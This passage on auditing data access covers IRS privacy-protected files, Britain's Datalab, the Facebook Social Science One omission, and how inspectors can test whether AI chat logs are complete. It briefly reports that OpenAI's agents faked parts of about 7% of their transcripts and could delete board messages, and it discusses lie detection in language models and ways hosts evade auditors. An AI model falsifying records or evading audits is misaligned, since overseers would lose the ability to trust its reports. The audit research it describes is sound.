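### Good tables, poor regressions

Barrientos and colleagues tested whether noisy results would be accurate enough for tax research. They couldn't use the raw returns, so they ran strictly private methods 100 times each on the public-use file for 2012 and on a national survey of about 158,000 people.

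Simple tables were accurate. In a table counting the people in each income band of the survey, the share below any cut-off was typically off by at most about half a percentage point with an ε of 0.1, which is very strong privacy protection. With an ε of 1, the largest error was typically 0.06 points.

Regressions, which economists use constantly, did much worse. A regression estimates how one thing changes with another while holding other factors fixed. In the survey, each extra year of education was associated with 17.5% higher annual earnings for women. The table shows the results of estimating this figure with the most accurate private method. A conclusion "matched" if the noisy estimate had the same sign and statistical significance as the true one and their error margins overlapped.

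| ε | Middle 90% of noisy estimates | Matched, ordinary error margins | Matched, margins that allow for the noise | Typical width of those margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.7% to 27.1% | 4% | 75% | 32 times the true width |
| 1 | 12.0% to 23.5% | 24% | 86% | 15 times |
| 5 | 16.1% to 19.0% | 62% | 93% | 4 times |

With an ε of 1, a researcher could get error margins that were either narrow and usually misleading or too wide to be of much use. Barrientos and colleagues call this a "good case" because the regression's other factors and the tax file gave worse results. They conclude that a usable regression needs an ε of at least 5, which is a lot of privacy loss to allow for one question.

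The main reason is that a regression needs many numbers from the data, and the method must add noise to each. For a regression with six coefficients, the privacy budget has to cover

$$\frac{(6+1)(6+2)}{2} = 28$$

separate quantities. The calculation then multiplies the noisy numbers together, which makes the errors larger. A few very high incomes add to the trouble, because the noise has to be large enough to hide them.

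The IRS receives over 160 million individual returns a year, about 900 times as many as the public file contained. With that much data, a regression on the whole population might be accurate, though not one on a small group.

### Between the old file and the new one

In October 2024, three IRS officials set out the plan in *Synthesizing the Supplemental Synthetic Public Use File* (Bryant, Rexrode and Gutierrez, 2024). Published tables would be available to anyone, synthetic returns to anyone who needed them and asked, and the validation server to vetted researchers whose questions required it.

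In June 2026, the IRS said on its *SOI Tax Stats* page that its files of redacted returns for 2012 to 2015 were no longer available, and it promised a synthetic file "in the next few months". Its schedule of releases for October to December 2026 doesn't list that file. With the old files withdrawn, a newcomer can't get even a redacted return from the IRS for any year after 2011.

Brookings' *Sharing more, protecting more* is more optimistic. It reports that the project has moved beyond a research prototype, the IRS now helps pay for it, and the team is adapting the tools for state governments. But the 2024 server used public data in place of real returns, and USAFacts still described it as under development in February 2026. Outside researchers don't appear to be using it on real returns yet.

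A new Commerce Department policy could make this harder. *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) bans added noise in anything the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publish. The two agencies must round or group figures instead, and may withhold them only as a last resort. The policy doesn't apply to the IRS, which is part of the Treasury. If the Treasury adopted the same policy, the server could no longer release results in their present form, and the IRS would need people to check them again.

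### Britain's Datalab

HM Revenue and Customs, Britain's tax authority, has run a research facility called the Datalab since 2011. Researchers must complete training and become accredited, and their projects must help the authority do its job. They work on records without names in a controlled room or through a remote session, and staff check the results before releasing them. Anyone who reveals a taxpayer's identity can face up to two years in prison.

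Unlike users of the American server, Datalab researchers can examine individual records, so they can spot errors and run any regression without added noise. Remote access also saves them a 417-mile journey, but it relies more on their honesty because a host can't easily tell who else is looking at a researcher's screen at home.

### A leak from inside

The American penalties didn't deter Charles Littlejohn, a contractor who worked with IRS data. He gave Donald Trump's tax returns to The New York Times, and later gave the news organisation ProPublica the tax records of thousands of the country's wealthiest people. According to prosecutors, he made his searches broad to hide what he was looking for, then avoided the controls on large downloads by uploading the files to his own website. He pleaded guilty in 2023, and in January 2024 a judge gave him the maximum sentence of five years. The IRS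 later said the breach affected more than 400,000 taxpayers, most of them businesses.

Littlejohn had passed the agency's vetting and knew the law. If he had only had access to a smaller extract, like the ones researchers receive, he could have taken less, whatever his motives. His case also shows the limits of access logs, which record a search but not its purpose.

### Addresses for immigration enforcement

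In 2025 the IRS itself released records for a purpose the law didn't allow. In July, under an agreement with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), it began processing requests for the last known addresses of up to 1.28 million people whom ICE suspected of being in the country unlawfully.

The law allows such requests only under strict conditions, and ICE had to supply an address for each taxpayer. Raymond reports that the IRS's procedure accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even if it wasn't a real postcode. The IRS had shared 47,289 records by the time a judge blocked the policy in November 2025.

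The Treasury's inspector general also found that the agreement didn't meet the requirements for protecting taxpayers' data, according to Law360's *IRS-ICE Data Sharing Deal Lacked Safeguards, TIGTA Says*. On 8 September 2026 an appeals court unanimously upheld the block, as Bramwell (2026) notes in *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that the procedure processed millions of records "without any individual review". She called the government's argument that the block hindered law enforcement a complaint for Congress.

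Locked rooms and output checks can't stop a host that decides to hand over the records. Section 6103 helped because it was specific enough for taxpayer groups to sue over and win, but ICE had already seen 47,289 addresses by the time of the ruling. A public body that held chat logs would need an equally specific law, and someone outside that body should approve any request from another agency before it releases the records.

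### Using the tax rules for AI data

Most outsiders who inspect AI data risk a lawsuit, a judge's sanctions or the loss of future work if they leak it. A criminal penalty for revealing a user's identity would be a stronger deterrent, and could still apply after the contract ended. It should also cover the AI company's own staff and contractors, since Littlejohn was an insider. It would need an exception for researchers who report that supposedly anonymous data can be traced to individuals, because the failed Australian bill threatened such researchers.

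The IRS's review before publication is a worse model. The agency is seldom the subject of the research it hosts, so researchers usually lose little when it protects its confidential processes. An AI company with the same right could remove most of an audit of its safety filters. An independent party should decide which details are dangerous to publish.

Mock data only let inspectors test their programs. Synthetic logs with realistic proportions of languages, conversation lengths and blocked answers could also let them work out how large a sample to request. The text of the conversations would be harder to invent. A language model trained on real chats might repeat a real tenant's story, and chats written from scratch could mislead inspectors, as WildChat misled Anthropic's research partners.

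An auditor could also use the server's two budgets, seeing fairly precise figures during the investigation and adding more noise to those in the public report. This should work for counting how many users received dangerous medical advice. It may not work for testing whether an update made that advice worse for teenagers, after allowing for changes in what they asked, because that would require a regression.

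## How an inspector can tell whether the data are complete

In 2018 Facebook agreed to share data with academics through Social Science One, an organisation led by the political scientist Gary King and the law professor Nathaniel Persily. Social Science One chose the researchers without Facebook's involvement, and Facebook had no right to approve their findings. But the US data left out about half of the country's Facebook users, and nobody outside the company noticed for well over a year.

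### The missing half of Facebook's users

King and Persily write in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* that they expected the work to take two months, but it took twenty. Facebook had paid a $5 billion fine after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained millions of users' data. Facebook's lawyers sometimes argued that privacy rules barred researchers from analysing individual records, even without names. King and Persily disagreed, but after more than a year they accepted differential privacy as a compromise.

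The dataset came out in early 2020. It summarised how different groups of people had viewed, clicked on and shared 38 million web links, with noise added to the counts. It included only links that users had shared publicly more than 100 times. King and Persily warned that the noise and the missing links could mislead researchers, and they published statistical methods to help. They thought that using the data with these methods would usually be like having a large sample of the original data, but no method could correct for an omission that nobody knew about.

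In August 2021 Facebook published a report on the most widely viewed content in the United States. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, compared it with the Social Science One data and found that they didn't match, according to Engadget. Facebook then admitted that the researchers' data covered only Americans with a "political page affinity" score, which was based on the pages they followed. People who seldom interacted with political pages had no score, and Facebook had left them out, which it blamed on a technical error. The Social Science Research Council's *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) adds that Facebook thought its data on other countries were accurate, which makes sense because it calculated the scores only for Americans.

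Smith (2021) reports in *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers* that researchers lost months of work and some feared for their doctorates. One of the researchers, Cody Buntain, said they "should have demanded more effort to show validity in the data".

Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner (2021) explain in *Interactions with Potential Mis/Disinformation URLs Among U.S. Users on Facebook, 2017-2019* that they could use Facebook's data only on the company's servers and kept no copy. Facebook had enlarged the dataset since its release, and they couldn't verify exactly what had changed. Two weeks after publication, they had to add a note saying that the paper described only half of American users.

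The gap damaged published findings less than its size suggests. In *Cracking Open the News Feed*, Guess, Aslett and colleagues (2021) repeated their analysis on the corrected data. The old version contained 77.3% of all shares but only 59.1% of all views, because the people missing from it shared much less than the others. Many estimates changed slightly, but the main patterns held. For example, older and more conservative users still shared more links from unreliable news sites.

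Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) report a larger change in an addendum to their research note. They had estimated that fake news made up 10% of clicks in the dataset, but the corrected figure was 7%. The mistake had made Facebook look worse than it was, which is some evidence that the mistake was unintentional.

Their study also shows that a documented gap can distort results, in this case more than the hidden omission did. In data from Nielsen, an audience-measurement company, only 2.5% of clicks from Facebook went to fake news. The difference between 2.5% and 7% came from the rule about 100 public shares, because people share fake news publicly more often than other links they see.

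Allen and colleagues had also come close to finding the omission. When they applied the 100-share rule to Nielsen's data, they got 7%, not the 10% in Facebook's dataset. But they could explain the difference in other ways, such as people using phones instead of computers. The corrected data matched Nielsen's exactly.

### Ways for data to fall short

AI data can be incomplete for several reasons, and the inspector can see some of them much more easily than others.

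| Problem | Example | What the inspector sees |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted before the inspection | OpenAI allegedly deleted billions of chats after The Times sued | Nothing, unless a list of the deleted records survives |
| Never logged | Hospitals have no common standard for recording the use of AI in patients' care | Nothing |
| Outside the agreed scope | METR and Redwood could not study the agents' earlier message boards | A limit stated in the agreement |
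| Substituted | OpenAI replaced some of the chats the newspapers had selected | Ordinary records, unless the inspector kept the original list |
| Redacted | OpenAI made 19 billion redactions in the ChatGPT sample | Marks where the text used to be |
| Falsified | OpenAI's agents faked parts of about 7% of their transcripts | A record that may look genuine |

An inspector can at least warn readers about redactions and limits on the data's scope. Finding the other problems usually takes evidence from outside the dataset, as it did for Giglietto.

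### What a sample can rule out

Suppose an inspector searches 20 million randomly chosen conversations for a particular harm and finds no cases. If the harm occurs in a share $p$ of all conversations, the chance of finding none is $(1-p)^{20{,}000{,}000}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

$$p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{20{,}000{,}000} \approx \frac{3}{20{,}000{,}000} = 1.5 \text{ in } 10 \text{ million}$$

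In an archive of 10 billion conversations, the inspector could be 95% confident that there were no more than about 1,500 cases. This assumes that the search detects every case in the conversations it covers.

A search that finds copies also gives only a range for the total. OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim copies of the newspapers' works in the ChatGPT sample. If the sample is random, that count is consistent with a true average of about 15 to 36 copies in samples of that size, or about 15,000 to 36,000 copies in an archive of 20 billion conversations.

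Now suppose the host replaced 5% of the 20 million conversations and can't say why the originals are missing. The inspector still finds no cases, but has learned nothing about the million that disappeared. They represent about 5% of the archive, or 500 million conversations. In the worst case, every one of them contained the harm:

$$0.05 \times 1 + 0.95 \times \frac{3}{19{,}000{,}000} \approx 5\%$$

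The upper limit has risen from 1,500 cases to 500 million. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the missing conversations, so a bigger sample wouldn't help if the same 5% were missing from it.

To restore the original limit, the inspector has to assume that the conversations went missing for reasons unrelated to the harm, so that it was no more common in them than in the rest. The 19 million originals are then a random sample, and the limit is about 1,600. If the host also chose the replacements at random, they count too and the limit returns to 1,500. Weaker assumptions give results in between:

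| How common the harm is in the missing conversations | Upper limit in 10 billion |
|---|---|
| As common as in the rest | 1,600 |
| 10 times as common | 2,300 |
| 100 times as common | 9,400 |
| Present in all of them | 500 million |

Publishing such a table lets readers choose the assumption they find believable. The first row is hard to defend if users deleted the missing chats themselves, because people probably delete chats about crime or illness more often than chats about recipes. The users missing from Facebook's data also differed from those included.

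The inspector can partly test the assumption. If a list of the missing conversations survives, it may show whether they were unusually long or came from particular months. Recovering even a few from a backup would help more. If the host recovered a random 3,000 of the missing million and none contained the harm, the upper limit would fall from 500 million to about 500,000, which is still a poor result.

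### Hosts that cheat

A host that wants to mislead an inspector can leave out records in a way that is harder to detect than Facebook's accidental omission. Suppose a chatbot refuses 10% of requests for legal help in English and 30% of those in Spanish. The company could release 1,000 conversations in each language, chosen so that the refusal rate is 10% in both and the topics, dates and lengths match those in its full records.

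*Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) describes an algorithm that picks samples like this, and shows that the fraud is hard to detect in theory and in practice. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) tested defences and found that combining several statistical tests greatly limited how much a host could cheat, but careful manipulation could still pass, especially if the host knew which tests the auditor would run. Large samples helped most. The paper advises auditors not to let the host choose the sample, and to keep the right to see the full dataset or request more of it.

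Sending questions directly to the model avoids this problem, but the host can change the answers. Suppose the auditor asks 100 questions on behalf of a minority group, the model's approval rates for the two groups differ by 15 percentage points, and the auditor allows a difference of 5. The host could pass by changing ten answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) proves that the number of answers a host must change grows with the unfairness it has to hide and with the size of the smallest group. Cheating is therefore easier when the auditor asks only a few questions on behalf of a minority.

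A company can also mislead without altering anything. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) considers a developer that trains many models and shows the auditor only the one that looks best. Even an auditor who retrains that model with the same data and code will get the same result and find nothing wrong. The paper's remedy is for the developer to register its plan for choosing a model before it starts. A host could do the same for logs by publishing its rule for selecting them before anyone looks at the results.

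### When more data can replace deeper access

In work published in November 2026, Goyal and colleagues simulated three audits to measure the extent to which more data can make up for not seeing inside a model. For each audit, they trained a small neural network to do the auditor's job. The network's size represented the auditor's computing power.

One audit used 1,650 small models to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people. Another looked for swapped answers in about 1,500 small models, where the developer had reported the model's answer to a different question, choosing one that reversed the result but seemed equally confident. The third tried to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Scores for the last two audits range from 0.5, which is no better than guessing, to 1.

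| Audit | Effect of more queries | Effect of seeing inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between two groups | Error fell by 0.04 to 0.10 with all but the smallest auditing networks | Error fell by 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Swapped answers | None if the auditor saw only the answers: the score stayed at about 0.5 | Score rose by 0.08 with the model's raw score, 0.06 with its last internal layer and 0.05 with its first |
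| Lies | Score rose by 0.17 without internal layers, 0.06 with them | Score rose by 0.13 with the last layer, and by 0.01 or less with each further layer |

More data could therefore replace access to the model's internal layers when the auditor wanted an average, because the answers already contained the information. For detecting lies, more data was only a partial substitute. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers scored 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 scored with 100 transcripts and one layer. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts and one layer scored 0.98. Mistral's model was an exception, because more data could make up for the missing layers. For detecting swapped answers, no amount of data was enough on its own.

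The lie detectors also did badly on kinds of lie that weren't in their training data. With the most data and full access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and more data sometimes made the score worse. So a company shouldn't be able to settle an argument about access by showing that a detector works on one kind of lie.

Goyal and colleagues tested queries to models, not usage logs. The transcripts of lies came from a public benchmark, and the other two audits used tiny models, so an inspector can't use these figures to work out how many logs are needed. The reason for the difference probably applies to logs too. More logs give a better estimate of how often a chatbot refuses Spanish speakers, but if the host has altered the logs, the inspector needs a second source of information to compare them with.

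### Checks an inspector can use

The inspector should choose the sample, as the newspapers did in New York. It is safer still to make the host fix its list of records first and use a later public lottery to pick the sample, so that neither side can steer the choice. The sample would still miss any records left off the list.

Preservation should begin before the host knows what the inspector wants. News Plaintiffs say that OpenAI keeps chats in searchable form for 30 days before compressing or deleting them, and they quote its lawyer as saying that this includes chats already marked for deletion. A regulator that could freeze those records without warning would get a month of nearly complete data. But the freeze would also keep chats that users wanted to erase, which is what made the New York order unpopular. A milder rule would prevent companies from choosing what to keep after a scandal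 by requiring them to save a random one in 10,000 conversations as they take place and delete each after a fixed period.

Inspectors can also plant records. They open ordinary accounts, hold conversations with the chatbot, and later check whether the host's data include them unchanged. Suppose the host has removed or altered a share $a$ of its records, and each of $k$ planted conversations has a chance $q$ of passing for a real user's. If the host leaves alone any it recognises, the chance of catching it is

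$$1-(1-qa)^k$$

With 100 planted conversations and 5% of the records affected, the inspector has a 99% chance of detecting the problem if the host can't recognise any of them. If the host recognises nine in ten, the chance falls to 39%. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits* uses a similar number to describe test questions hidden among an auditor's queries. To make planted accounts harder to recognise, inspectors need to give them different payment cards, locations and habits. Varied habits also help reveal gaps that affect only some kinds of user. A few planted Facebook accounts that followed no political pages might have exposed the missing half of users immediately, while accounts that followed politics keenly would have found nothing.

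Planted conversations are a poor test of completeness when the host hands over only a small sample. If the sample includes one conversation in a thousand, probably none of 100 planted ones will appear in it, so the inspector should look for them in the host's full list of conversations instead.

Real users can provide the same check by donating their data, and the host can't recognise their chats as tests. Researchers have for years used donated data to study Facebook. For *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026), users gave an app permission to see which pages and groups they followed. Those lists show what users could have seen, but not what Facebook actually showed them.

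The Markup's *How We Investigated Facebook's Most Popular Content* (2021) came closer to that by using a panel of people who shared their news feeds. The panel was tiny compared with Facebook's 220 million American users, but when The Markup counted viewers the way Facebook had, it got a top 20 similar to the one in the company's report. When it counted how often each site appeared instead, many sensationalist sites ranked above mainstream news. The panel data therefore supported Facebook's figures but also showed that the company's choice of measure had made Facebook look more respectable.

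Chatbot users could donate copies of their conversations for an inspector to look up in the host's list. If users donated 2,000 chats and all of them were there, the inspector could be 95% confident that the list was missing no more than 0.15% of chats like them. That figure may not hold for other chats, because people who donate chats probably have less to hide than people who don't, and few will donate a conversation they have deleted. The inspector should do the matching, so that the host can't quietly restore the missing chats.

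Comparing the logs with separately reported totals is easier. If a company tells investors that its chatbot handles 2.6 billion messages a day, but its logs for a day contain 2.1 billion, it needs to explain the difference. Such totals can reveal large gaps but not the loss of a few thousand embarrassing chats, and they often come from the company itself, as Facebook's report did. They are still useful because a company that hides records has to make every other figure it publishes match the incomplete logs.

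An inspector can check completeness better with two records of the same events than with a total. At OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 random messages from the agents' board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their final set accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board, although gaps in individual transcripts reduced the coverage to a little over 90%. With a sample this small, the estimate is imprecise. If they had found 97 of the messages, for example, the true share could have been anywhere from about 91% to 99%. The board itself may also have been missing messages. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, and by the day before, agents had gained enough control of the system to delete messages fairly easily, though the researchers saw no sign that any had done so.

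A company can make later tampering detectable by publishing a commitment to each day's logs, using a Merkle tree as it could for a training corpus. If a user then deleted a conversation, its hash would remain, so an inspector could count the deletions without reading any conversations. The company could still leave a conversation out before publishing that day's commitment. To make such omissions detectable, it could give users a receipt for each conversation that they or an inspector could check against the commitment.

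When none of these checks is possible, the inspector has to rely on the host's word. A statement under oath is more reliable, but it may still need testing. Vincent Monaco of OpenAI signed five declarations in the New York case. In one, from May 2025, he said the company had no mechanism for searching a large set of chats for specific content. The news plaintiffs say in a motion, which OpenAI disputes, that Monaco's later testimony showed this was false. They could make that accusation only because their lawyers had questioned him in person.

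Penalties also work better against some kinds of dishonesty than others. *Adversarial Multiplicity* assumes that a company will avoid outright fabrication for fear of severe punishment, but may risk being selective if it can describe the choice in vague terms such as "post-processing". A sworn statement should therefore give the number of records that existed, the filters the host applied, the number of records each filter removed, and the number the host has deleted since a given date. Facebook would probably have found its own mistake if it had been required to state how many American users the data covered.
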